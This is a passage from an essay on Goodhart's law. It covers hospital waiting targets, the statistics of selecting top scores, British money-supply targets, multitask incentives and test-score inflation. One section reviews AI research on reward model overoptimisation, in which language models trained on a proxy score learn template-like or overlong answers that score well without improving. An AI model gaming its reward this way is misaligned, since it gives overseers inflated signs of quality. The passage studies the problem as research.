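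Managers might have achieved this by neglecting other patients or manipulating the list, so the same team checked for both. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) used admission records, which give the time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission. Managers were accountable for a different figure, the number of people still on the list past the limit. The team estimated the policy's effect by subtracting the change in Scotland from the change in England.

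| Outcome | Estimated effect of the policy in England |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait exceeded by only one patient in ten | 55 days shorter |
| Wait exceeded by three patients in four | about 1 day longer |
| Planned admissions from the waiting list | up 11 per cent |
| New patients put on the list | up 8 per cent |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | no clear change |
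| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | down 0.33 percentage points |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attack patients | down 2.1 percentage points |

Some manipulation did occur. Managers could suspend patients, whose waiting time then stopped counting, or remove them from the list. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within three months. For every extra percentage point, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, but it also removed 14 more from the list and suspended eight more. The team found no sign of harm in death rates and suggested that much of the removal and suspension may simply have been better list-keeping. But they acknowledged that their measures of quality were crude and covered only patients whom hospitals had treated, which left out anyone removed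 from the list and never treated.

The admission records also leave out any time patients wait before a doctor decides to admit them. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues covering 2006 to 2009, when official waits fell drastically but the total time patients spent waiting in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list. This suggests that by then the official wait had become a poor guide to how long patients really waited. It does not refute the earlier findings, which end in 2004 and include a rise in the number of people joining the list.

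So the target did advance the goal, at least at first, though there was also some manipulation. Davies's argument helps to explain the success. Patients mind long waits in themselves, and the most obvious way to end a wait is to treat the patient. The hospitals also received more money during these years. The results held after a correction for this, but managers with growing budgets have less need to cheat. As the target became harder to meet, redefining the start of the wait may have become easier than shortening it.

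### Whether proxy failure is an inherent risk

Cases like these make a law without exceptions hard to defend, and John and colleagues do not propose one. Their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* describes many kinds of system in the same terms: a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The regulator may be a government, a market, a population of peahens or a circuit in the brain. They argue that the proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal whenever the feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer many ways to score well on the proxy while partly bypassing the goal. The proxy then diverges unless something counteracts the pressure. In a summary published by the University of Bonn, the researchers add that this pressure does not necessarily make a measure useless.

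This account is most valuable for showing that a proxy can fail without anyone intending anything. Newborn opossums have to crawl to their mother's pouch and find a teat, and an observer in 1920 counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. If speed is the mother's proxy for a healthy infant, selection will favour strong forearms, and an infant with strong forearms may beat a healthier one. But the article reports no measurements showing that the winners are less healthy.

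The general claim has a similar problem. Pressure can explain why a proxy gets worse, and a constraint that balances the pressure can explain why one holds up, so no outcome could count against the theory unless somebody measures the pressure or the constraint beforehand. Any divergence, however small, also counts as a "failure". The article's table of examples, from body counts in Vietnam to search engines, lists cases in which somebody had already claimed a failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often targets fail. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to this kind of failure.

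The journal printed the article with commentaries by other researchers. One commentator welcomed the aim but thought that a fully general account was still missing, and that talk of "goals" and "agents" was misleading in physiology and engineering. That writer proposed treating proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to feedback. Another denied that the count of dead rats in Hanoi was a faulty proxy, and saw it as part of a colonial project that exploited people in many ways. The word "goal" therefore needs care, because whether a scheme failed depends on whose purpose we take it to have served. A third pointed out that organisations often adopt metrics because subjective judgements can be unjust, so a regulator who abandons a corruptible metric may end up relying on opinions that can also be corrupted.

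"Inherent risk" is defensible as a statement about evidence. The fact that a proxy has tracked a goal well doesn't show that targeting the proxy will advance the goal. The size of the risk depends on the ways people have to improve the proxy alone. In Hanoi, people could collect the bounty on rats by cutting off their tails without killing them. English hospital managers could reduce recorded waiting times by suspending patients from the list or delaying adding them, but for several years they mostly treated more patients.

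## How selecting the highest scores weakens the link

When a university admits the applicants with the highest marks, those students will on average know less than their marks indicate. Marks will also be a poorer guide to who knows more among the admitted students than among all the applicants. Selection has both effects without changing how anyone studied or how examiners marked the papers, and they occur even if nobody cheats and no applicant knew what the marks were for.

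Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms by which pursuing a proxy can weaken its link to the goal:

- Regressional effects occur because a high score is usually due in part to a favourable discrepancy, so anyone who selects high scores also selects favourable discrepancies.
- Extremal effects occur because very high scores can arise in conditions unlike those in which people observed the link.
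- Causal effects occur when a decision-maker intervenes and the intervention itself changes the connection between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial effects occur when other people, with aims of their own, respond to the proxy.

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal effects. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a decision-maker keeps only the cases that score above a threshold they choose.

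### The top one per cent of marks

Suppose that learning, G, follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The discrepancy, ξ, follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25, and it is independent of learning, so pupils who know more are no luckier than the rest. The mark, M = G + ξ, then has a variance of 1.25, and its correlation with learning is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

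Learning accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the variance in marks, so a pupil's expected learning is 0.8 times the mark when both are measured from the average. If the average mark is 60 and one unit is worth ten marks, the best estimate of learning for a pupil with 90 marks is equivalent to 84 marks. The table shows the results of stricter and stricter selection.

| Pupils selected | Average mark | Average learning | Average discrepancy | Correlation of mark and learning |
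|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top 10% | 1.96 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Top 1% | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.76 | 3.01 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Average learning keeps rising as the selection gets stricter, so selecting by marks works. A university that could observe learning directly would do only a little better, since the 1 per cent of pupils who have learned most average 2.67. But within the selected group, marks are a less reliable guide to who has learned more. For two applicants chosen at random, the one with the higher mark has learned more in about 85 per cent of cases. For two applicants from the top 1 per cent by marks, the figure is about 66 per cent.

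The correlation falls because the selected marks lie close together, while the discrepancies vary nearly as much as before. The relation between marks and learning has not changed. An extra mark still stands for 0.8 of a mark's worth of learning, and the correlation among all the applicants is still 0.89. So a university that finds entrance marks a poor predictor of success among its own students can't conclude that they are a poor way to choose students. The same effect may help explain why, among Koltun and Hafner's highly cited scientists, the h-index agreed only modestly with awards even before its decline.

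The regressional effect arises only when the discrepancy between proxy and goal varies from case to case. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four effects and hold that no inexact measure can avoid it, which is slightly too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that exceeds the goal by the same constant in every case. It is inexact, but it ranks every case correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Examiners' random slips in adding up marks are enough to cause the effect, even though nobody can exploit them, because pupils who gained from a slip will be overrepresented at the top of the list.

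### Beyond the range anyone has checked

The normal example assumes that one relation between marks and learning holds at every level. Extremal effects arise when it doesn't.

Suppose that studying alone for h hours a week raises a pupil's learning over a year by 3h − 0.1h² marks. A researcher who has data only on pupils studying up to 6 hours a week fits the straight line 2.4h, which is within 0.9 marks of the true gain throughout that range. A scholarship fund then uses hours of study as its proxy for progress and picks the few applicants, out of thousands, who study for 30 hours a week. The line predicts that they will gain 72 marks, but they gain nothing because exhaustion cancels the benefit. Pupils who study for 15 hours a week gain the most, at 22.5 marks, so the fund should have picked them.

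Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The relation is the same everywhere, but someone has approximated it from too few observations or chosen a simpler formula. The ideal gas law, which Box used as an example, is another case because it fails at high pressure. His advice to prefer simple descriptions is therefore riskier when people use them to look for extreme cases.

The relation itself can also change at some boundary, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change of regime. In one of their examples, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so the same difference in readings no longer corresponds to the same difference in damage. In another, wind speed varies with height differently above the lowest layer of the atmosphere than within it, so someone who learned the correct relation near the ground may still be wrong higher up.

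In practice, regressional effects are easier to foresee than extremal ones. A school can estimate how much luck affects its marks by giving pupils a second version of the test and seeing how far the top scorers' marks drop, but it can't learn from ordinary pupils what happens to those who study for thirty hours. Extremal effects can also do more damage, because stricter selection can lower the average value of the goal, which never happens in the normal example.

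### Thick and thin tails

The normal example may be too reassuring, even if the discrepancy is pure luck, because very large values are so rare under a normal curve. A value six standard deviations above the average is more than a million times rarer than one three standard deviations above it. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a value falls as a fixed power of that value, so doubling the value might make it only six times rarer. Such a distribution has a thick tail. When a score is extreme, either the goal or the discrepancy must be unusually large, and it is more likely to be the one with the thicker tail.

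In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out the consequences for several pairs of distributions, assuming that the discrepancy and the goal are independent.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Average goal as selection gets stricter | Correlation among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising | Falls towards zero very slowly |
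| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level | Falls to zero |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of the whole population | Becomes negative, then returns to zero |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | Keeps rising | Approaches 1 |

The correlation falls very slowly. In the example with marks, it is still about 0.35 among the top one in a million. Where the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes a better guide as people select more strictly, which is the opposite of Strathern's slogan. For instance, if estimates of towns' populations are all wrong by a few thousand, they may rank villages badly, but the places at the top of the list will be large cities.

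Selecting the highest scores can even make the correlation between score and learning negative among the pupils admitted. Suppose a pupil's score is learning, which runs from 0 to 1, plus a discrepancy that follows a power law whose density falls with exponent 3.5. If the selector admits everyone who scores at least 3, a pupil with no learning needs a discrepancy of at least 3, and a pupil with full learning needs at least 2. Under this power law, discrepancies above a high threshold exceed it by two-thirds of the threshold on average. The admitted pupils with no learning therefore score 5 on average, and those with full learning score 4.33.

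The selection that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call harmful is harmful only compared with milder selection. However strict it becomes, the average goal in this case doesn't fall below what a random choice would give. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently thicker tail, the average goal among the selected approaches the average of the whole population as selection becomes stricter. If the error has a thin enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit.

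### A correlation of 0.99995

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the thick-tailed case. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent for 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any measure of learning, health or scientific merit could reach.

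The rule relies on strong assumptions. The discrepancy must be independent of the goal and follow a power law, and the goal must have an upper limit. If the discrepancy and the goal are both normally distributed, following the rule leads to poor choices. In the example with marks, where the correlation is 0.89, the university would stop at the top half of applicants, whose average learning is 0.71, even though the top 1 per cent average 2.38.

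The rule is only rough even where its assumptions hold. Suppose learning is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the discrepancy follows the power law just described, and the correlation is 0.99. Average learning is then 50 without selection. It rises to 93 in the top 14 per cent and 97 in the top 3.5 per cent, then falls to 94 in the top 1 per cent, 83 in the top 0.1 per cent and 67 in the top 0.01 per cent. The rule recommends selecting the top 14 per cent, but selecting the top 1 per cent gives a slightly higher average, even though it is stricter than ideal.

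A heavy tail in the goal makes a larger difference. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, both the goal and the discrepancy follow power laws, and the discrepancy has a much thicker tail. The rule would set the limit at about one in 256, but the harmful effect appears only at about one in four million.

Correlation alone, whether high or modest, therefore does not show whether strict selection is safe. That also depends on how often very large discrepancies occur, and ordinary data contain few of them.

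### When goal and discrepancy are related

Luck and learning may not be independent. Families who help their children learn may also pay for coaching in examination technique, so that pupils who know more also have more favourable discrepancies. Or the pupils who know least may be the ones who guess most. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and classified the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter and stricter:

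- In the benign case, the correlation among those selected falls to zero, but the average goal still rises towards its maximum.
- In the weak case, the average goal stays below some level that is less than its maximum.
- In the strong case, the average goal falls to its minimum.

By the later paper's definition, there is no Goodhart effect if the measure stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum. That paper also uses "weak" and "strong" differently from the 2024 paper, in which "weak" meant a correlation near zero and "strong" meant a negative one. When the goal is evenly spread and the discrepancy follows a power law, the effect is strong by the 2024 definition. It is weak by the later one because the average goal returns to its ordinary level rather than its minimum.

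Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when goal and discrepancy are both normal, the outcome is benign as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, whether or not the two are related. The relation changes only how much of a high score reflects the goal. In the example with marks, expected learning is 0.8 times the mark if learning and discrepancy are uncorrelated, 0.71 times the mark if their correlation is 0.5, and equal to the mark if it is −0.5.

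At a fixed pass mark, this makes a positive relation worse for the university. But a university usually has a fixed number of places, and then the positive relation is better. The top 1 per cent would average 2.52 in learning with the positive relation and 2.31 with the negative one. When pupils who know more are also luckier, their marks are inflated but easier to tell apart from everyone else's.

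When the discrepancy has a thick tail and depends on the goal, selecting the highest scores can severely lower the goal. In an example that Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed, very large discrepancies occur almost only where the goal is close to its minimum of zero, so selecting the highest scores pushes the goal towards zero. The goal falls faster in this example when the discrepancy has a thinner tail, so a thicker tail is not always worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the average goal falls without limit, even though the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. These examples prove that such outcomes are possible, but not that they are common.

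A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is closer to a real problem. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure of the user's satisfaction underestimates this drift. Among 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the program, the measure had a 0.8 correlation with true satisfaction. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, since they chose the rules of the simulation.

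### Over-optimised reward models

AI developers have produced most of the direct evidence on how strict selection can become before it backfires, because a computer can generate and score thousands of candidates. To make a language model more helpful, developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for an answer's quality. Developers can use it to pick the highest-scoring of n answers to the same question, or to train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

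In the best-known experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, selected answers by their proxy scores, and then scored those answers with the gold model. As the selection became stricter, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

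For the best of n answers, they found that the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = a/2b, and at d = a/b it has disappeared. Because d grows very slowly with the number of answers, it is about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, held up better.

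Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the decline on its own, because expected quality would then always rise with the score, as it does in the example with marks. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to regressional effects but think extremal effects caused most of the decline. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of a reward model's training data, so the model gives high scores to answers that are far too long. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects, because the models they used were not capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

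*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the decline is not universal. It studies picking the best of n answers when quality has an upper limit. Its theory agrees with the earlier results on tails, but adds that even normally distributed errors can make the chosen answers worse than random ones. This happens if the errors vary most for the worst answers, because the highest scores then go mainly to bad answers with very large errors. The paper's simulations confirmed these patterns.

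They also examined 13 existing reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth by score were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One reward model did best when it chose between two answers, and its share of correct programs had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by the time it chose among 32. Three others lowered the share of correct programs from the start, and by 7.6 to 17.1 points with 32 answers. The other 59 combinations showed no such problem, but 32 answers per question is far fewer than the 60,000 in the earlier experiment.

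It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether selecting the highest ones will do harm. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling 7B, a reward model, gave to 16,000 pieces of text were roughly normally distributed, which they took as a sign that its errors had thin tails. But in the study by Gui and colleagues, a Starling model of the same size was among the three that did harm from the start. The spread of the highest scores in that study did not predict where limiting the number of answers would help. To find out, developers have to check whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. A reward model's ordinary accuracy in ranking answers was also a good predictor, about as good as a test confined to the top of the range.

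Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of human feedback can support. They modelled the task as choosing among normally distributed values using noisy comparisons. In this model, the maximum gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if selection is strict enough to use them. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent. Experiments over that range fitted the formula well, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward models.

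### Training on the score

Unlike picking from a fixed set of answers, training a language model on a score produces new answers in each round for the next round to select from. The model's answers can therefore become very different from those used to check the proxy.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a cheap AI judge to score each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger judge, not used in training, periodically graded the models on different questions. On the medical questions, the cheap judge's score rose to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and averaged 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

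A constant difference in the two judges' generosity could explain a gap between their scores but, as Yang and colleagues point out, it could not make one score fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the stronger judge might become less accurate as the answers change. However, they found that the answers had become more alike and more like templates, as one would expect if the model had learned to satisfy general criteria such as "well-organized" without improving the content.

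Accuracy on ordinary cases can also be a poor guide to which AI judge to use for training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges to compare short stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered at once. But according to a larger reference model, the judges that answered at once produced the better story-writing model in seven of eight matched comparisons.

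In one case, a writer trained with a reasoning judge that was right about 83 per cent of the time on the fixed set saw its rating rise to 803 and then fall to 501. A writer trained with an untrained version of the same judge, which was right only 60 per cent of the time, was rated 542 at the same point. The more accurate judge was still the better choice if training stopped at the peak. Raychev and colleagues note that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and that a smaller check with a different reference model was inconclusive.

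*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from the theorems about tails. It argues that developers can never specify or train for exactly what they want, that severe failure under strong optimisation is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The theorems do not show that severe failure is the default, because they describe harmless cases as well as harmful ones, and we cannot tell which case applies without knowing more about the discrepancy. In narrow settings with a trusted standard, researchers have also predicted or measured where the decline begins.

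Gui and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are confined to the top-scoring one in 10,000 answers, they can change the average quality of the highest-scoring answer out of 32 by at most about 0.3 per cent of the possible range. A developer could therefore test the model on 32 answers at a time, find nothing wrong, and still get bad results when choosing the highest-scoring answer out of 10,000.

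## How intervention and strategic behaviour break the link

A university that selects applicants by their marks doesn't change how much they have learned. But a school that wants higher marks has to change something, and the change may raise marks without increasing learning. Whether this happens depends on why marks and learning were correlated, which nobody can tell from the correlation alone.

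### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions that can break a perfectly real link. In the diagrams below, arrows run from cause to effect.

One thing may cause both the goal and the measure:

vocabulary ← reading at home → reading speed

Suppose a school wants to improve pupils' vocabulary but measures their reading speed, since both grow with the time pupils spend reading at home. If home reading accounts for three-quarters of the variance in each, and the other influences on them are independent, their correlation is 0.75. The school then persuades every pupil to read for an hour each evening. Vocabulary and speed both improve, but because all pupils now read for the same amount of time, the correlation falls to zero, and speed no longer indicates which pupils have larger vocabularies. From then on, anything else that makes pupils read faster, such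 as training their eye movements, need not improve their vocabulary.

Or the goal may affect the measure through an intermediate step:

understanding → finished homework → term mark

Pupils who understand the work finish their homework, and the teacher bases the term mark on what they hand in. The school then opens a homework club where helpers supply the answers. Everyone now hands in finished homework and marks rise, but nobody understands more, and the marks no longer depend on whether a pupil understands the work.

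Finally, someone can change the measure directly:

learning → mark ← the teacher's corrections

Marks become useless as a sign of learning if a teacher gives every pupil 80, and less useful if the teacher raises only a few pupils' marks.

People can make these mistakes even if they understand the original relationship perfectly. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, someone uses a model of wind speed to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. More measurements taken before construction would not have helped.

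### Britain's money supply after 1971

Goodhart made his remark after relationships of this kind had failed at the Bank of England. In the 1960s British officials gave the money supply little weight. The Radcliffe Report of 1959, quoted in *The 1981 Budget*, had held that the money supply was not by itself a reliable policy measure. Officials set ceilings on bank lending to restrain credit. They also supported a cartel run by the large London banks, which fixed the interest the banks paid on deposits.

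Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls why the lending ceilings worked badly. Companies had agreed overdrafts they could draw on at any time, so borrowers rather than banks decided how fast lending grew. If they expected tighter controls, they borrowed early, so the threat of a restriction could increase lending. In 1969 the Treasury wanted figures on unused overdrafts, but the banks' chief executives resisted because they suspected that officials would try to control the total almost as soon as they could see it.

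Meanwhile the Bank's economists had found that they could predict the amount of money people held fairly well from incomes, prices and interest rates. In 1972 one economist concluded that such equations could be "a useful guide for monetary policy". By then the authorities had ended both the ceilings and the cartel, under a September 1971 policy called Competition and Credit Control. They intended to control credit through interest rates and the sale of government debt.

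*The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper by Hacche, fitted the equations to data from the end of 1963 to September 1971 and tested them against what followed. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, the typical error was just under 1 per cent. The equation underpredicted M3 growth in nine of the next ten quarters, and eight of those errors were more than twice the typical one. For M3 held by companies, the error in one quarter exceeded 11 per cent.

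Hacche's main explanation was that banks had begun to compete. They bid for large deposits and issued certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed term. Deposits now paid more relative to other investments, so companies held more of them. The old equations could not include this effect because nothing like it had happened while the cartel lasted.

An invented example shows how such a change can defeat a policy. Suppose companies hold £100 billion in deposits when deposits pay as much as other investments, and £5 billion less for each percentage point more that other investments pay. The cartel keeps the deposit rate at 4 per cent. When other rates rise from 6 to 8 per cent, deposits fall from £90 billion to £80 billion, and an economist concludes that each one-point rise in other rates reduces deposits by £5 billion. Once banks compete, they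 respond to the same rise by raising the deposit rate from 4 to 5.6 per cent. The gap then widens only from 2 points to 2.4, and deposits fall to £88 billion. An official who wanted deposits to fall by £10 billion gets a fall of £2 billion. If the banks raised their rate by more than other rates had risen, deposits would grow.

Companies in this example respond to the gap as they did before. The economist's figure mixed a fact about companies with a fact about the cartel, and the new policy abolished the cartel. Economists' forecasting equations are often mixtures of this kind, and the Lucas critique is that they therefore shouldn't be carried over to a new policy. Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and constraints separately and work out what they would do under the new policy. Hacche took a step in that direction by adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equations,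 which made the growth in companies' deposits and in total M3 easier to explain. But Hacche warned that even the new equations might not be a reliable guide to the future. Lucas's remedy depends on choosing parts that are stable. Chadha (2015) writes in *The Science of Monetary Policy* that the inflation of the 1970s led economists to look for monetary rules that took account of changing incentives.

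The episode illustrates the Lucas critique better than the slogan about measures and targets. M3 had already become unpredictable when Britain first published a target for the money supply in 1976. A banking reform had broken the relationship. The reform was part of a new method of controlling credit, so Goodhart's phrase "for control purposes" fits loosely.

Officials soon returned to partial direct control with the "corset", which Goodhart helped to devise at the end of 1973. It penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and it lasted until June 1980. In March 1980 the government had announced a four-year plan to reduce the growth of a sterling version of M3 from 7–11 per cent to 4–8 per cent. *The 1981 Budget* judges that the government had chosen the wrong aggregate. Goodhart, by contrast, thought that any aggregate would become unreliable if a central bank chose it.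 Hacche's results for M1, a narrower measure of money, are compatible with both views. The M1 equation was significantly wrong in only two of the ten quarters, but nobody knows how it would have done if the government had targeted M1.

### Paying for one task out of several

The banks that bid for deposits did so for their own business reasons, and made the Bank of England's equations less accurate as a side effect. People have a stronger reason to influence a measure when their pay depends on it.

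Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week with a class. An hour of ordinary lessons adds 2 points to learning and 1 to the exam score. An hour of drill on old exam questions adds 0.2 to learning and 3 to the score.

| | Lesson hours | Drill hours | Score | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the school pays for scores | 9 | 1 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Afterwards | 2 | 8 | 26 | 5.6 |

The score more than doubles, but learning falls by over two-thirds. A ministry that relied on the old ratio of learning to score would have expected learning of about 39.

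Whether a reward changes behaviour depends on its size. If a teacher values each point of learning at £1 and receives a bonus of £p for each point of score, a lesson hour is worth £(2 + p) to the teacher and a drill hour £(0.2 + 3p), so drill is worth more once p exceeds 0.9. With a bonus of £0.80 per point, the teacher keeps the existing timetable, but with a bonus of £1, the teacher replaces lessons with drill as far as the school's rules allow.

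*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave this problem its standard form. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do several things but can measure only some of them. Economists had mostly treated incentive pay as a trade-off between motivating people and exposing them to the risk of losing money through bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that it also shifts people's attention from one task to another. They used the model to explain why fixed wages are so common, and why a homeowner seldom offers a builder a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and easy to measure.

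1. For a fixed wage, the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work and does not mind how it is divided between speed and care.
2. The homeowner can therefore ask for some of each, and gets both.
3. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, every hour moved from care to speed earns the builder more, so the builder takes no care at all.
4. A job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, so a fixed wage is better than any bonus.

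The conclusion holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, but it depends on the builder doing some careful work without a bonus, out of habit, pride or enjoyment. If builders did no work without a bonus, paying them a fixed wage would get nothing built.

When the tasks compete less sharply, a moderate bonus may be best. Leaving risk aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for a teacher who has one measured and one unmeasured task comes to

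best bonus = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2, the best bonus is 0.5 when k is a quarter, and zero when k is a half. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, k is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁. So the model does not condemn pay for test scores as such. The answer turns on k, and people who argue about such schemes rarely have an estimate of it.

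Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it closely. Fast-food chains, for instance, let franchise holders keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of the chains' own restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. According to the theory, this difference is due to ownership, since franchise holders lose money if they neglect the restaurant's long-term value and salaried managers don't.

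A proxy can draw effort away from the goal even when nobody is thinking about bonuses. Braganza describes a model of science by Smaldino and McElreath in which researchers never change their methods in response to incentives. Laboratories that publish more train more of the next generation of researchers, and careless methods produce more papers, so careless methods spread. Braganza combined such selection with the multitask model in a simulation. Selection pushed practices towards the proxy, but people's own commitment to the goal could keep them from serving the proxy alone.

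### Gains that disappear on another test

Educational testers knew of the danger long before Goodhart or Campbell. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardised tests. Lindquist wrote that wide and continued use of a test would "tend to reduce the correlation between the test series and the criterion series", meaning the correlation between the scores and what the testers wanted to know.

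Researchers can check whether this has happened by giving pupils a second test, on the same subject, that nobody has prepared them for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) did so in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. Teachers there felt strong pressure to raise scores, though they faced no formal penalties. The district had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. Scores were in grade equivalents, where 0.1 was one month of schooling and 3.7 was the national average for third-grade pupils in spring.

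In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on the old test. The figure fell to 3.7 when the new test was introduced, partly because its national comparison group was more recent and harder to beat. By 1990 it had risen to 4.3. The researchers then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 randomly sampled schools, and the median school scored only 3.83, or 3.7 against an up-to-date comparison group. Parents who read the district's results would have thought the typical school was six months ahead of the country in mathematics, but it was only average on the test the same schools had been taking four years earlier.

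Pupils may not try hard on a test that counts for nothing, so the researchers also gave a sample of them a second version of the new test, with different questions and no consequences. The median pupil scored 4.8, against 4.9 on the official version. Lack of effort therefore can't explain the six months. The result also suggests that pupils had learned to do the kind of question the new test contained, and had not just memorised particular answers.

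In reading, by contrast, the median pupil did about as well on the old test as on the new one. But the median school's reading score had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain to inflate.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the study concerns an unnamed district and unnamed tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because the district feared political embarrassment, but as a result nobody else can check their finding. Later evidence from Kentucky is easier to check. In the early 1990s the state began rewarding and punishing schools according to its own tests. The legislature required the tests to follow the plan of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey that carries no consequences for individual schools. Koretz reports that after two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters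 of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. Studies of several states have often found such differences, though not everywhere.

### Altered answers in Chicago

Some teachers go beyond drilling pupils and cheat. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had pupils' answers to every question on a multiple-choice test taken between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes in grades three to seven.

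Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that a teacher had falsified pupils' answers. First, scores should jump in one year and then stall or fall in the next, because the pupils have learned nothing extra. Second, the answers may look odd, as when half a weak class gives the same correct answers to the last and hardest questions, or when pupils miss easy questions and get hard ones right. Either sign can appear without cheating. In most classes the two were only weakly related, but among classes with the oddest answers, a jump followed by a fall was far more common than that weak relation would predict. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes a year.

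They had reason to call this a minimum. When they altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who cheats crudely, correcting six answers for half the class, their method detected fewer than 60 per cent of the cases. When they imitated a good teacher whose class made the same gain, it wrongly flagged cheating only 2 per cent of the time.

In spring 2002 the city let them test the method. They picked out suspicious classes from that year's results, and a few weeks later the city retested these and some others under supervision. The table shows the average gain since the previous spring, in test-score points.

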